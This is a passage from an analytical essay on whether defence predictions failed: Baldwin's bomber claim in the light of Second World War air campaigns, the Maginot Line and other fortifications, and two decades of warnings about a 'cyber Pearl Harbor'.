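- Civilian morale will collapse.
- Only retaliation can protect a country.

Baldwin made the first and last of these claims in 1932. He came close to making the one about morale when he asked whose morale would be "shattered quickest".

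Some bombers reached their targets in every major campaign. On September 7, 1940, during the Battle of Britain, the struggle for control of the air over southern England, hundreds of German bombers attacked London in daylight. In the Blitz, the mainly nighttime bombing that followed, the defenses were at first almost useless. More than 400 bombers attacked Coventry on the night of November 14, and the British shot down about one.

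Whether an air force could bear its losses depended mostly on darkness and escorts. On December 18, 1939, German fighters shot down about 12 of the 22 British Wellington bombers that flew to Wilhelmshaven by day without escorts. Britain soon moved most of its bombing of Germany to the night. Germany made the same change in the fall of 1940, after losing more than 1,700 aircraft of all kinds in about four months.

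The American Eighth Air Force, based in England, still believed that large formations of heavily armed bombers could defend themselves in daylight. Its doctrine assumed that a well-planned and well-conducted attack, "once launched, can not be stopped" (quoted in Grabow, 2008, *Schweinfurt Raids and the Pause in Daylight Strategic Bombing*). On August 17, 1943, the Eighth sent 376 B-17 bombers to attack ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and an aircraft factory at Regensburg. Their escorts could fly no farther than eastern Belgium. The Americans lost 60 bombers and wrote off another 11, a total of 19% of those sent.

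On October 14 the Eighth Air Force sent 291 bombers back to Schweinfurt and lost 77, or 26%. (Other accounts give 60 lost on the raid, so the 77 probably includes aircraft that returned too damaged to repair.) The Eighth then stopped raiding deep into Germany without escorts for more than four months.

These American commanders are easier to criticize than Baldwin, because they had seen what happened to both British and German bombers in daylight. But they were under pressure to show results, because in early 1943 Churchill had nearly persuaded President Roosevelt to merge their force into the British one. They also had bad information. After the August raid, bomber crews claimed to have shot down 288 German fighters, but German records showed a total loss of 27. Grabow concludes that senior leaders were slow to accept what their crews already knew. By the foresight standard, the belief that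 bombers didn't need escorts is probably a clearer failure than anything Baldwin said.

Bombers found it harder to hit their targets than to get past the defenses. In 1941 a British civil servant, D. M. Butt, examined more than 600 photographs taken by night bombers. Among crews who thought they had attacked their target in Germany, only about one in four had come within five miles of it. Over the industrial Ruhr, where there was more haze, only one in ten had.

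American investigators concluded after the war that the attacks on ball-bearing factories had no measurable effect on essential German war production. But attacks on synthetic oil plants cut German aviation fuel production by more than 90% between April and September 1944. Bombing could therefore do decisive damage, though only after years of failure and with far larger forces than most prewar theorists imagined.

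**Civilian morale did not collapse** in Britain or Germany, although bombing made many people exhausted and miserable. In 1938 a group of London psychiatrists expected three to four million psychiatric cases in the first six months of bombing, but far fewer occurred. In Germany, where bombing killed several hundred thousand civilians, most people kept working until near the end of the war.

Prewar pessimism may even have made the Blitz easier for the British to bear. Airminded's *It's that quote again — V* cites a 1942 Manchester newspaper, which argued that people had resigned themselves to Baldwin's dictum before the war and then found the raids less deadly than they had expected. The Germans had instead relied on Hermann Göring's promise that no enemy bomber would get through. This is only one newspaper's opinion, but it is plausible.

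**Baldwin was wrong to call retaliation the only protection.** British fighters did far more to protect Britain in 1940 than British bombers. Raids on Berlin that August didn't deter Hitler from attacking London, and he presented the attacks as revenge. After the RAF burned much of Lübeck in March 1942, Germany bombed Exeter, Bath, York and other historic English cities. Fear of retaliation may have discouraged both sides from dropping poison gas on cities, so Baldwin's claim wasn't completely wrong.

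### How a 5% loss can support both verdicts

Suppose defenders destroy 5% of the bombers on every raid. For the people being bombed, the bomber gets through, since 95% of the aircraft survive and some of the rest drop their bombs before crashing. But a British bomber crew normally had to complete about 30 operations before it could rest, and at that loss rate its chance of surviving 30 raids is 0.95^30, or about 21%.

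| Aircraft lost on each raid | Aircraft that survive one raid | Crews that survive 30 raids |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 74% |
| 2.3% | 97.7% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 21% |
| 10% | 90% | 4% |
| 19% | 81% | 0.2% |

RAF Bomber Command lost 8,325 aircraft in about 364,500 flights during the war, an average loss rate of 2.3%. The table applies the same risk to every crew on every raid, but new crews were in more danger and some periods were much worse than others. It also counts crews who parachuted into captivity as lost. Still, about 44% of the men who flew with Bomber Command died (about 55,500 of roughly 125,000).

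Grabow reports that in the fall of 1943, American crews also calculated their odds and put their chance of finishing the required 25 missions at 7%. This implies that they expected to lose about 10% of their aircraft on each mission.

A commander also has to consider how quickly the force can replace its losses. An air force that loses 5% of its aircraft per raid and flies eight raids a month loses about a third of them each month. The Eighth Air Force was losing bombers at about that rate before it stopped the deep raids. A country with enough factories and flying schools might sustain this for some time, even though most of its crews would not survive. Whether the losses are "bearable" therefore depends on whether the crew, the commander or the government is judging.

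### The deaths that planners expected

In 1937 British officials estimated the casualties from a knock-out blow. They assumed that Germany could drop 600 tons of bombs a day for 60 days, that each ton would kill or injure 50 people, and that a third of these would die. That makes 36,000 tons of bombs, 1.8 million casualties and 600,000 deaths.

German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain during the Blitz, from September 1940 to May 1941, and about 60,600 over the whole war, including those killed by V-1 and V-2 missiles. The six-year total was about a tenth of the deaths planners had expected in two months.

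Many bombers still got through. Germany dropped a little over 40,000 tons of bombs during the Blitz, slightly more than the planners had assumed, but over about eight months instead of two, so the planners overestimated the pace of the bombing by a factor of about four. Most of their error was in how deadly the bombs would be. They expected nearly 17 deaths per ton and the real figure was about one, an overestimate by a factor of about 16.

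The planners based the figure of 50 casualties per ton on German raids on London in the First World War. Using all the raids on Britain in that war would have given them about 16. They had that lower figure, so they could have known that 50 was high. A pessimistic figure is reasonable for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, but it isn't a good central forecast.

Some of the gap may also be due to precautions the fear inspired, such as shelters, the blackout and the evacuation of about 1.5 million people from the cities in September 1939. These probably don't explain most of it, because even the Allied raids on Hamburg and Dresden killed far fewer people per ton of bombs than the planners' 17. The Hamburg raids in July 1943, which started a firestorm, killed roughly four per ton, and the Dresden raids in February 1945 killed about six.

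### Which year to choose

A critic can reach almost any verdict on Baldwin's prediction by choosing which date to judge it by. In the summer of 1940 German bombers got through to London by day, but with losses that Germany wasn't willing to keep taking. That winter they got through at night with very few losses. By May 1941 British night fighters carrying their own radar had begun to increase those losses.

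In October 1943 most of the American bombers reached Schweinfurt, but their air force couldn't continue such raids. It could a few months later, because long-range fighters such as the P-51 Mustang could escort bombers all the way to Berlin and were destroying the German fighter force. Baldwin had pictured fighters only searching for bombers, not clearing a path for them. The defense could still win at night. On March 30, 1944, Bomber Command sent 795 aircraft to Nuremberg and lost 95, or 12%.

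By 1945 some of the worst prewar fears no longer looked exaggerated. On the night of March 9, about 280 American B-29s dropped some 1,700 tons of bombs, mostly incendiaries, on Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. That is close to 60 deaths per ton, more than three times what the British planners had assumed. The Americans lost 14 aircraft, or about 5%. On August 6 three B-29s, one of them carrying an atomic bomb, flew to Hiroshima without being intercepted.

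The atomic bomb made the modest version of Baldwin's claim much more important. If defenders destroy 90 of 100 bombers carrying conventional bombs, they have won a great victory. If each bomber carries an atomic bomb, the ten that remain can destroy ten cities.

Baldwin told the Commons in 1932 that the potential of air warfare was "incalculable and inconceivable", but he gave no sign of expecting an atomic bomb, so Hiroshima is not good evidence of his foresight. He was talking about the next war and its opening minutes. Germany did bomb Polish towns in the first hours of the war, but the first heavy raids on London came a year later, after Germany had captured airfields in France.

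## Did the Maginot Line and other modern fortifications fail?

Germany captured those airfields in the six-week campaign that made the Maginot Line a byword for failure. According to HistoryNet, the Merriam-Webster dictionary defines a Maginot Line as any "defensive barrier or strategy that inspires a false sense of security". People who use the name this way may mean that the forts didn't do what France built them to do. They may also be making the independent claim that the forts helped Germany win by using up money and troops and making the French feel safe.

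The newest full study is *The Maginot Line: A New History*, by the Cardiff historian Kevin Passmore. In *What Was The Maginot Line?* (2025), which introduces an excerpt from the book, Passmore says that he wants to study the forts without judging them. Reviewers gave verdicts anyway, and they read the book very differently. The Spectator's review is headlined *The greatest military folly of modern times* (2025). History Today's *‘The Maginot Line’ by Kevin Passmore review* reports that Passmore considers the Line's contribution to the defense of France mixed. The Critic's *Was the Maginot line really such a failure?* credits him with showing that the Line was neither in the wrong place nor considered invulnerable, though he thinks it had too many troops.

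### What France built the forts to do

In *La place des systèmes de fortifications modernes dans la stratégie française* (2000), the French army engineer Guichard quotes two supporters of the 1930 law that funded the Line. Ferry, who spoke for parliament's army committee, said the forts would allow a fairly weak covering force to break up a sudden invasion while the rest of the army mobilized. Colonel Fabry said that nobody was asking for forts that could withstand sieges, and that the covering troops needed to hold out for a few days.

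Saving manpower was important because France had about 40 million people and Germany about 70 million. The French army also knew that it would soon have fewer conscripts, since so few children had been born during the First World War. Three purposes of the Line are well documented from before the Second World War: protecting the eastern frontier, covering mobilization, and holding ground with fewer men. A commission that studied the project in the 1920s advised its successors against treating a fortified position as impregnable or basing a strategy on fortifications alone.

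It is harder to show that France built the Line to push a German attack toward Belgium. In *The Maginot Line*, Lyman interprets Passmore's book as saying that the Line was "a means to channel the enemy to the north". He calls this his biggest surprise, although he used to teach the fall of France to British officers. HistoryNet attributes a similar view to "various historians", that France hoped to fight on another country's soil.

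French planners certainly expected the Germans to come through Belgium, since they sent their best troops there as soon as the invasion began. But this doesn't show that they built the line to direct the Germans there. Neither Ferry nor Fabry mentions Belgium in the passages that Guichard quotes, though a politician could hardly have told parliament that he wanted to send the German army into a friendly country. Jean-Jacques Becker's encyclopedia article *Maginot Line* gives other reasons for leaving the Belgian border without large forts. Forts there would have suggested that France meant to abandon Belgium in a war, and the ground near the coast was too wet for deep tunnels. Anyone who infers the builders' aims from the route the Germans took in 1940 is relying on hindsight.

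Politicians and generals expected more of the forts as the 1930s went on. In March 1935 the war minister, Louis Maurin, asked the deputies how anyone could imagine that France was still thinking of attacking after it had spent billions on a fortified barrier. According to Guichard, France decided in May 1939 to stay on the defensive behind the Line while it rearmed, but he doubts that any system of forts could have made this possible. Protecting France for as long as rearmament took was a very ambitious goal compared with covering mobilization for a few days, and a critic who doesn't say which goal they mean can call the Line a success or a failure.

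History Today says the Line achieved the modest goal of letting the French army mobilize behind it in September 1939. That was an easy test, because most of the German army was fighting in Poland.

### What happened in 1940

The main Line ran from Longuyon, opposite Luxembourg, to the Rhine. Passmore counts 19 large artillery forts, 32 smaller infantry forts, and many shelters and gun positions between them. The largest fort, Hackenberg, had a crew of about a thousand and tunnels up to 96 meters underground. Other stretches were much weaker. Ng writes in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the "Mechanical Force"* that only concrete blockhouses and machine-gun nests defended the gap along the Saar.

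On May 13, 1940, German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Sedan, Monthermé and Dinant, all beyond the northwestern end of the Maginot Line. The French high command had considered the area safe because the Ardennes forest and the river protected it, and had built fortifications there only to delay an enemy until reinforcements arrived. Ng says the high command had also assigned three of its worst divisions to defend the area, and thinks this decision probably did more than any other to lose France the war.

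That mistake is hard to excuse under the foresight standard. In 1938 General Gaston Prételat had run a map exercise in which a German force came through the Ardennes and reached the Meuse in about 60 hours, and the high command did little about it. But the generals have a partial excuse, because Germany adopted the Ardennes plan late. Its original plan was to sweep through Belgium to the coast, which, according to History Today, would not have been so immediately disastrous for the French.

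The Germans attacked the Line itself in only a few places. In mid-May they took La Ferté, a small fort at the far end of a later and weaker extension. It had just over a hundred men and was armed only with machine guns and antitank guns. German engineers blew open its armor and dropped smoke grenades inside. The ventilation failed, and all or nearly all of the crew died.

The largest attack came at the Saar gap on June 14, the day the Germans entered Paris. By then the French high command had moved many of the field troops stationed between the forts to other fronts and told the garrisons to prepare to withdraw. HistoryNet reports that more than 1,000 German guns bombarded the gap, and that the defenders killed about 1,000 Germans and wounded about 4,000 before the line broke.

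The Germans also captured a handful of other small forts, mostly by damaging their ventilation, but they didn't take any of the large ones by force. Zager (2017) writes in *Book Review* that they fired 3,000 heavy shells at one of the large forts, Schoenenbourg, whose garrison refused to surrender. The armistice took effect on June 25, but some garrisons held out until early July and gave up only when their government ordered them to. According to a plaque at Schoenenbourg, its men were "handed over" to the enemy on July 1 "without having been defeated".

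The plaque is accurate, but the large forts never faced a determined assault by the main German army. They withstood the attacks that Germany did make, which doesn't show that they would have withstood such an assault in May. By late June the Germans had won the campaign and could wait for the garrisons to run out of food or be ordered to surrender.

Italy declared war on June 10 and attacked through the Alps later that month. Dereymez (2014), in *La ligne Maginot des Alpes*, calls the Alpine forts a decisive element in the fighting and says they made it possible to stop the Italian offensive. The Italians took part of the coastal town of Menton and very little else. The mountains, the bad weather and Italy's poor preparation also helped the French.

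### Did the Line help France to lose?

StrategyPage's *Book Review* points out that very little of the fighting that led to the fall of France took place on the Line. The more serious criticism is that the forts weakened the army that had to fight elsewhere.

Becker argues that France spent immense sums on the Line that should have gone to tanks and aircraft. Parliament authorized 2.9 billion francs in 1930. Ng puts the final cost at about 5.3 billion and History Today at about six billion, roughly twice the original sum. But the arms programs of 1936 and 1938 totaled 26 billion francs, though the franc had lost some of its value by then.

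France had plenty of tanks by 1940. Ng counts 3,254 of them facing Germany, compared with about 2,500 on the German side. But nearly all the German tanks served in ten armored divisions, while France had only about 1,000 in comparable formations and scattered most of the rest among the infantry. Buying more tanks would not have fixed how France organized them. The argument for buying aircraft is better, since France had too few modern fighters, but aircraft bought in 1930 would have been badly out of date ten years later, while concrete fortifications age more slowly.

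Critics have a stronger case about the years before 1936, when fortifications were the only large item with reliable multiyear funding. They don't need hindsight to make this argument. In December 1926 Marshal Philippe Pétain, who had commanded the French army late in the First World War, told the army's supreme council that the forts would cost five billion francs while the army needed six billion for weapons. He said the army had to come first, and that building the forts would give the nation a false idea of its security.

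Pétain was right about the false security, and for good reasons, but it is less clear that France could have followed his advice. The war minister observed that parliament would never approve the ten billion francs needed to rebuild the army. Voters who had just lived through the First World War were much more willing to pay for forts than for an army that could march into Germany. If parliament had rejected the forts, it might well have spent the money on something other than defense.

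The forts were supposed to save manpower, but this is where they did worst. Ng writes that 36 French divisions sat on the Line in 1940, facing about 19 German ones. Guichard similarly counts 35 infantry divisions in the army group that held the Line, and 32 in the one that advanced into Belgium, where the French expected the main battle. Matching the German numbers on the Line would have freed about 17 French divisions for use elsewhere.

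The forts didn't need so many men. Their crews numbered just over 20,000, and nearly all the rest were field troops whom commanders had chosen to put there. Guichard blames the general in charge of that sector, who kept asking for reinforcements through the winter because his men were the only ones in contact with the enemy. The Critic reports that Passmore attributes the overmanning to a powerful lobby within the army. Ng adds that in May the high command took heavy tanks from the Sedan area to relieve La Ferté, while German armor was about to break through ten miles away.

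Some overmanning of the Maginot Line was a predictable result of building it, not just bad generalship, because any general would hesitate to leave a barrier lightly defended when it had cost billions and the government had praised it for years. But extra divisions would have helped only if the generals had kept them in reserve near the Meuse. The army meant to serve as the reserve had nothing to do with the Line, and the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, had sent it toward the Netherlands.

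French propaganda showed the Maginot Line as a continuous wall of battleship-like forts. Zager notes that German intelligence had more accurate maps of the Line than the French public saw, so the public was probably misled about how safe it was. It is less clear that the generals were misled. They sent their best troops out to meet the Germans in Belgium, which they would not have done if they had believed that France could sit safely behind its forts. Passmore writes that this advance "owed much to a rejection of defensiveness", although the army's heavy commitment to the Line also hampered it.

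The forts may have done more harm to French diplomacy. Maurin's speech made it fairly plain to France's allies in eastern Europe that France would not come to their aid. But according to Guichard, French politicians had more or less settled on a defensive strategy by 1922, years before they decided to build the forts. The Line made that strategy more visible and probably harder to change.

Politics also affected how people remembered the Line. According to The Critic, the leaders of the Vichy government, which took power after the defeat, never blamed the Line for it, but Charles de Gaulle's followers did. De Gaulle had argued for mobile warfare, and Vinen says in *Bunker Mentality* that after 1945 the Gaullists treated the Line as a symbol of everything that had been wrong with France. In 1925, however, de Gaulle, then a captain, had written that fortifying its territory was a permanent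 national necessity for France. The Gaullists' motives are a reason to be wary of the phrase "Maginot mentality", though they don't make the Gaullists wrong.

Passmore defends the Line but also criticizes it. Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line*, the page for his research project, describes fortification as part of "a hubristic project to restore hierarchy" after the First World War and says that most officers never liked it. His evidence suggests that the project had serious faults but did not cause France to lose the campaign.

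Building the Maginot Line was a defensible decision given what France knew in 1930. Guichard argues that without the forts, a larger German army could have attacked anywhere. The French made their two worst mistakes later, when they left Sedan weakly defended and put far too many men on the Line, and the people responsible could have known better.

### Are fortifications obsolete?

The wider lesson many people draw from 1940, that fixed defenses can't survive modern weapons, is partly true. Truttmann (1980), in *La fortification française de 1940*, observes that technical progress always benefits the attacker of a fort first, because a fort is hard to alter once it is finished. In the 1880s, for example, France had just spent about 600 million francs on a new system of frontier forts when chemists developed a much more powerful explosive for shells. Tests on one of the forts in 1886 had devastating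 results. But within two years French engineers had worked out how to protect their forts with concrete, and in the 1890s they added steel reinforcement.

A new weapon can therefore defeat the forts that exist without making all future forts useless. Four later cases went different ways.

| Fortification | What success meant | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Liège, Belgium, August 1914 | Delaying the German march through Belgium until help came | The city fell on August 7 and the last forts on August 16 |
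| Verdun, France, 1916 | Keeping the Germans out of the city | The Germans took two major forts but never the city, and the French recaptured both forts that autumn |
| Eben-Emael, Belgium, May 1940 | Stopping the Germans from crossing the Albert Canal while the Allies moved up | German troops landed on the roof in gliders, and the fort surrendered the next day |
| Russian lines in southern Ukraine, 2023 | Keeping Ukraine from reaching the Sea of Azov and cutting the land route to Crimea | Ukraine advanced about ten miles at most |

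The forts at Liège mostly failed. The Belgians had built them to resist shells of up to 210 millimeters, but the Germans brought howitzers of twice that caliber. The forts held out for about eleven days, but historians disagree about whether this delayed the invasion at all, since the main German armies were not ready to march until about August 17.

However, a fort can fall and still serve its purpose. The French fortress of Maubeuge surrendered on September 8, 1914, after less than three weeks, and its commander later faced a court-martial. The court acquitted him, largely because Joffre acknowledged that the fortress had contributed to the victory on the Marne. It had tied down German troops and heavy guns during the battle.

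The French nearly lost at **Verdun** because they had learned the wrong lesson from such defeats. In October 1914 the high command decided that forts no longer mattered much and began to remove their guns and garrisons. When the Germans reached Douaumont, the strongest fort at Verdun, in February 1916, it held little more than the crews of its gun turrets, and they took it without a fight. Guichard cites an estimate that France lost 100,000 men because the fort fell, and Ng cites one of 200,000, though nobody can really calculate such a number. In March the French army ordered the forts repaired and rearmed. They held up the Germans for the rest of the battle, and that experience helped persuade France to build the Maginot Line.

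**Eben-Emael** failed by any standard. Its guns covered the nearby bridges. The Belgians expected a ground attack and had put no mines or obstacles on the fort's flat roof. About 80 Germans landed there and disabled many of the guns with shaped charges, which concentrate an explosion on a small point and can pierce thick armor. Other German troops captured two of the three main bridges intact.

In southern Ukraine, Russian troops had several months to lay minefields and dig trenches and antitank ditches in successive belts. Ukraine attacked in June 2023 with Western tanks and newly trained brigades, but by autumn the offensive had stalled far from the coast. Fortifications were only part of the reason, because Ukraine also lacked air superiority and Russia had plenty of artillery, helicopters and drones. But in September 2022, Ukraine had advanced some 40 miles in the Kharkiv region against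 a thinly held front with few prepared defenses. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had mobilized many more soldiers in the meantime, but it suggests that the fortifications helped Russia a good deal.

Four hand-picked cases can't show how often fortifications work, but Russia's success in 2023 is enough to refute the claim that they never work against modern weapons. The successful defenses were deep, and had artillery and field troops to support them and counterattack, which suggests that these features matter. Eben-Emael had little effective support. At Liège, the Belgian division stationed between the forts withdrew early and left their garrisons to fight alone. Guichard draws much the same conclusion from three centuries of French forts, which he thinks worked well only as part of a wider plan for the army.

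### Attacks that never happened

A list of famous sieges makes forts look less effective than they are, because when a fortified border deters an attack, there is no battle for historians to describe.

Suppose that an aggressor considers attacking ten fortified borders, decides that six are too strong, attacks the other four, and breaks through at three. Someone who studies only the battles will find that the forts failed three times out of four, when they failed at only three of the ten borders. The four battles also aren't a random sample, since a sensible attacker picks the weakest forts or waits until it has a weapon or trick that the defenders haven't prepared for, such as the gliders Germany used at Eben-Emael. This is a form of selection on failure, choosing cases because they went wrong, although here the attacker does much of the choosing.

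Historians can sometimes find deterred attacks in the attacker's own records, as Guichard does with the French forts of the 1870s and 1880s. Soon after defeating France in 1871, Germany thought itself strong enough to attack France and Russia at the same time. The elder Moltke gave up this idea as the new French forts went up, and around 1880 he decided that Germany could no longer beat France quickly and should attack Russia first. In the 1890s Schlieffen's staff repeatedly studied a frontal attack on the forts and found it unworkable, so he turned to Belgium. The forts had influenced German plans for more than 30 years by 1914, but a list of battles would contain almost nothing about them between their construction and that year.

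These records show that the forts diverted a German attack but did not prevent one. Germany invaded France through Belgium instead, which made the Belgians suffer but also brought Britain into the war as France's ally. Aspects of History's *The Maginot Line* similarly credits the later Line with helping to guarantee British intervention. That is doubtful for 1940, since Britain had declared war eight months before Germany invaded the Low Countries.

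A border may stay peaceful for reasons other than its forts. To credit the forts, a critic needs evidence that someone considered attacking and decided against it because of the defenses.

For the Maginot Line, this evidence is fairly good. Germany was certain to attack France, it changed its plan before attacking, and both the old plan and the new one avoided the strongest forts. The French therefore got the diversion that many of them had expected, but wasted it at Sedan. As a result of the diversion, the forts saw little serious fighting while the campaign was undecided. The biggest battle on the Line was at the Saar gap, one of its weakest sectors, after many of the field troops had left.

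## Has the prediction of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" failed?

No cyberattack has yet done to the United States what officials described when they warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor." But they didn't say when it would come, so their critics have no particular year to argue about, unlike critics of the Maginot Line, who can argue about what happened in 1940. Whether the officials were wrong depends on what they meant and how likely they thought such an attack was.

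### From 1991 to Panetta

The security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in June 1991. *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Straub, 2021) names three other people with some claim to the phrase, but Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton's study *Cyber Pearl Harbor* also takes 1991 as its starting point.

Elon University's collection of early internet predictions includes one from 1995 by Ronald Gove, who worked for a defense contractor. He believed that "we are facing an electronic Pearl Harbor", and that anyone with a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience could do a lot of damage. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace*, similar worries led the government to set up the Marsh commission in July 1996 to study threats to the country's infrastructure.

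Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* dates the first public use of the Pearl Harbor comparison to June 1996, five years too late, but it quotes some useful examples. That month the CIA director, John Deutch, said that hackers "could launch" such attacks. In July Jamie Gorelick, the deputy attorney general, told a Senate subcommittee that "we will have a cyber-equivalent of Pearl Harbor at some point". Deutch claimed only that an attack was possible, while Gorelick predicted one but set no deadline.

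Lawson and Middleton found that government officials did the most to promote the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor". The officials were often vague about who would attack and offered little evidence, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically.

Some people doubted the idea from early on. George Smith argued in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that the frightening scenarios had remained "only scenarios". Government Executive's *Computer security officials discount chances of 'digital Pearl Harbor'* (2003) reported that three security experts agreed the idea was losing credibility. One of them, James Lewis, pointed out that there had been more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks since he first saw the phrase in 1995, but no big headlines about cyberterrorism. This was a good reason not to expect terrorists to attack this way, but much weaker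 evidence about governments.

In a 2012 speech, Panetta defined a cyber Pearl Harbor as "an attack that would cause physical destruction and the loss of life" and would "paralyze and shock the nation". He gave no date but suggested that time was short, calling the present "a pre-9/11 moment" and saying that the attackers were plotting. His listeners could fairly conclude that he expected an attack within a few years, much as Attlee had concluded that Baldwin thought defense was hopeless.

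Panetta also said that intruders had already gained access to some of the computers that control American infrastructure. So he made at least three claims: that intruders were getting in, that they could use this access to kill people, and, by implication, that they might do so soon. The first claim could be true even if the third is false.

### What would count as one?

Not everyone used Panetta's definition. Smith's scenario had nationwide blackouts, dead telephones and a looted treasury, but no physical destruction. The political scientist James Wirtz, whom Straub quotes, imagined a weaker country using a cyberattack to disable American forces while its own troops seized what they wanted. Others emphasized the shock, because the 1941 attack united Americans behind a war.

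| What "cyber Pearl Harbor" could mean | Closest case | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| A very damaging surprise attack | NotPetya, 2017 | Yes |
| A crippled power grid | Blackouts in Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 | Only locally, and for a few hours |
| A cyberattack that disables a strong country's forces while a weaker one invades | Russia's attack on a satellite network that Ukraine used, 2022 | No. Russia was the stronger side, and Ukraine kept fighting |
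| Mass death | None known | No |
| A shock that changes policy | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Partly |

The attacks on **Ukraine's power grid** show that hackers can cause blackouts. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Both blackouts were much smaller than the one Panetta had described, which would shut down the grid across large parts of the United States.

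NotPetya was far more expensive. In June 2017 Russian military hackers spread this malware through Ukrainian accounting software, and it soon reached companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the American drug company Merck. It made their data unrecoverable, and American officials later put the total damage at about $10 billion. Someone who cared only about surprise and cost could say the prediction came true. But Pearl Harbor killed about 2,400 Americans, and NotPetya is not known to have killed anybody.

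**Volt Typhoon** is the American name for a group of Chinese state hackers. According to the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), the group has been inside the networks of American water, energy, transport and communications companies for more than five years. American agencies said in 2024 that it was preparing to disrupt them in a future crisis, which China denies. This strongly supports Panetta's claim about intruders, but the group doesn't belong in the table because nobody has shown that it has used its access to cause a major disruption.

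The fifth meaning is the easiest to satisfy. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers, and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast for nearly a week. The federal government then imposed its first mandatory cybersecurity rules on pipelines, which was a real change in policy but a small one compared with entering a world war.

Straub divides the analogy into the attacker's goal, the event itself and its effect on the public, and checks seven incidents against all three. Only Russia's campaign around Crimea met them all. That result is generous, because Russian soldiers took Crimea, and they did so before either blackout. Straub's definition of the event also doesn't require deaths. The event must be unexpected and damaging, and may involve a technical innovation, so even a large data theft can qualify, at least marginally.

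Such loose definitions make it easier to claim that the warning came true. Lawson and Valeriano (2020), in *The Russian ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ That Wasn’t*, describe several such claims. Commentators had applied the label to China's theft of personnel files from the American government and to SolarWinds, a Russian operation that got into federal agencies through a software supplier. A lawyer who had worked for President Trump applied it to a voting-machine attack that never happened. Lawson and Valeriano answer that the two real cases were espionage, and that a true cyber Pearl Harbor "would be tough to miss".

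They are right about what most officials meant. The event has not happened by Panetta's definition. Pearl Harbor itself may not meet that definition, because it shocked the United States but hardly paralyzed it. Straub cites the political scientist John Mueller, who called the attack a "military inconvenience" because most of the damaged equipment was nearly obsolete or soon repaired.

### Why has there been no such attack?

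The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in 2012 that cyberwar had never happened and probably never would. He defined an act of war as violent, political, and a means of forcing an enemy to do something. He classified the attacks he examined as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers. Rid's claim is narrower than it may sound, because his definition would exclude a cyberattack in which criminals wrecked a chemical plant for money and killed a thousand people. Such an attack would come very close to what Panetta feared.

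*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) gives a reason to think that such destruction is difficult. Slayton compares what each side gains from an operation with what it spends. Breaking into a computer is often cheap, because attackers and defenders are looking for the same flaws and the attackers need to find only one. If defenders fix 990 of a system's 1,000 flaws, attackers can still use any of the remaining ten. But defenders have full access to their own systems and can look for common errors before they start using the software. Slayton thinks most failures of defense have been failures of management.

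Damaging machinery is harder, because the attacker also has to understand how it works. Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. The attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. Engineers often pass on such knowledge in person rather than in writing, so getting it can take human spies. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the program by less than three months.

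Slayton's argument suggests that cyberattacks that cause physical damage are expensive, but she warns that a determined enemy may be willing to pay. Both the attackers and Iran thought that Iran's nuclear program was worth far more than they spent on Stuxnet, and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was also expensive and risky.

Stewart Baker, a former official at the National Security Agency, defended the warning in the Christian Science Monitor's *Cyber Pearl Harbor*. He argued that if Americans judged adversaries by their capabilities rather than their intentions, anyone good at cyberespionage could cause something that would "feel like" a cyber Pearl Harbor. Slayton's work suggests this goes too far, since stealing files doesn't require knowing how a power station works. Even if Baker was right about capability, a forecast must also account for intent, since several countries have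 been able to destroy American cities with nuclear weapons for decades and none has done so.

### Did preparation prevent it?

Supporters of the warnings can also reply that the United States prepared for an attack. The CyberWire's *Bye bye cyber Pearl Harbor* points to two decades of spending by companies, utilities and governments on defenses, trained staff, exercises and backup facilities. If this spending prevented the attack, the prediction was self-defeating.

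The evidence that Panetta's "cyber Pearl Harbor" speech led to better defenses is mixed. Congress never passed the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which Panetta had said was necessary. President Obama signed an executive order a few months after the speech, but the standards it produced were mostly voluntary. Companies also had a more immediate reason to improve their defenses, because ordinary criminals were constantly attacking them.

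Volt Typhoon is a bigger problem for this reply. If hackers were inside American utilities for more than five years, the defenses didn't keep them out, so something else must explain why they did no great damage. Perhaps they couldn't turn access into destruction, or their government feared retaliation. The CyberWire article suggests that an enemy who found a way to launch a crippling attack would probably wait to use it.

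Ukraine, which had prepared less, offers a rough comparison. In 2015 its grid was fairly weakly defended and it had an enemy willing to attack it, but the power still came back within hours, partly because workers could go to the substations and close the circuit breakers by hand. This suggests that even a successful attack may do less damage than Panetta described, though two blackouts are not much evidence, and a more automated grid might take longer to restore. Preparation has probably prevented many smaller attacks, but there is little reason to think it prevented a catastrophe.

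Other critics complain that the United States prepared for the wrong thing. C4ISRNET quotes Lewis, who said after Russia interfered in the 2016 election that the focus on infrastructure had produced "a cyber Maginot Line that our opponents easily move around". If he was right, the defenses at least diverted the enemy, as the real Line did. But Russia had reasons to interfere in an election regardless of those defenses, and foreign hackers also kept breaking into infrastructure.

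The criticism doesn't depend entirely on hindsight. Before the Russian operations, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. It is harder to show that officials would have noticed the interference sooner if they had worried less about power stations.

### What fourteen quiet years can show

Each year that passes without the predicted event should make an open-ended prediction less credible, by an amount that depends on how likely the event was supposed to be each year. If the chance of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" is 5% a year, the chance of not having one in the fourteen years since Panetta's speech is 0.95^14, or about 49%.

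| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of 14 quiet years (since 2012) | Chance of 35 quiet years (since 1991) |
|---|---|---|
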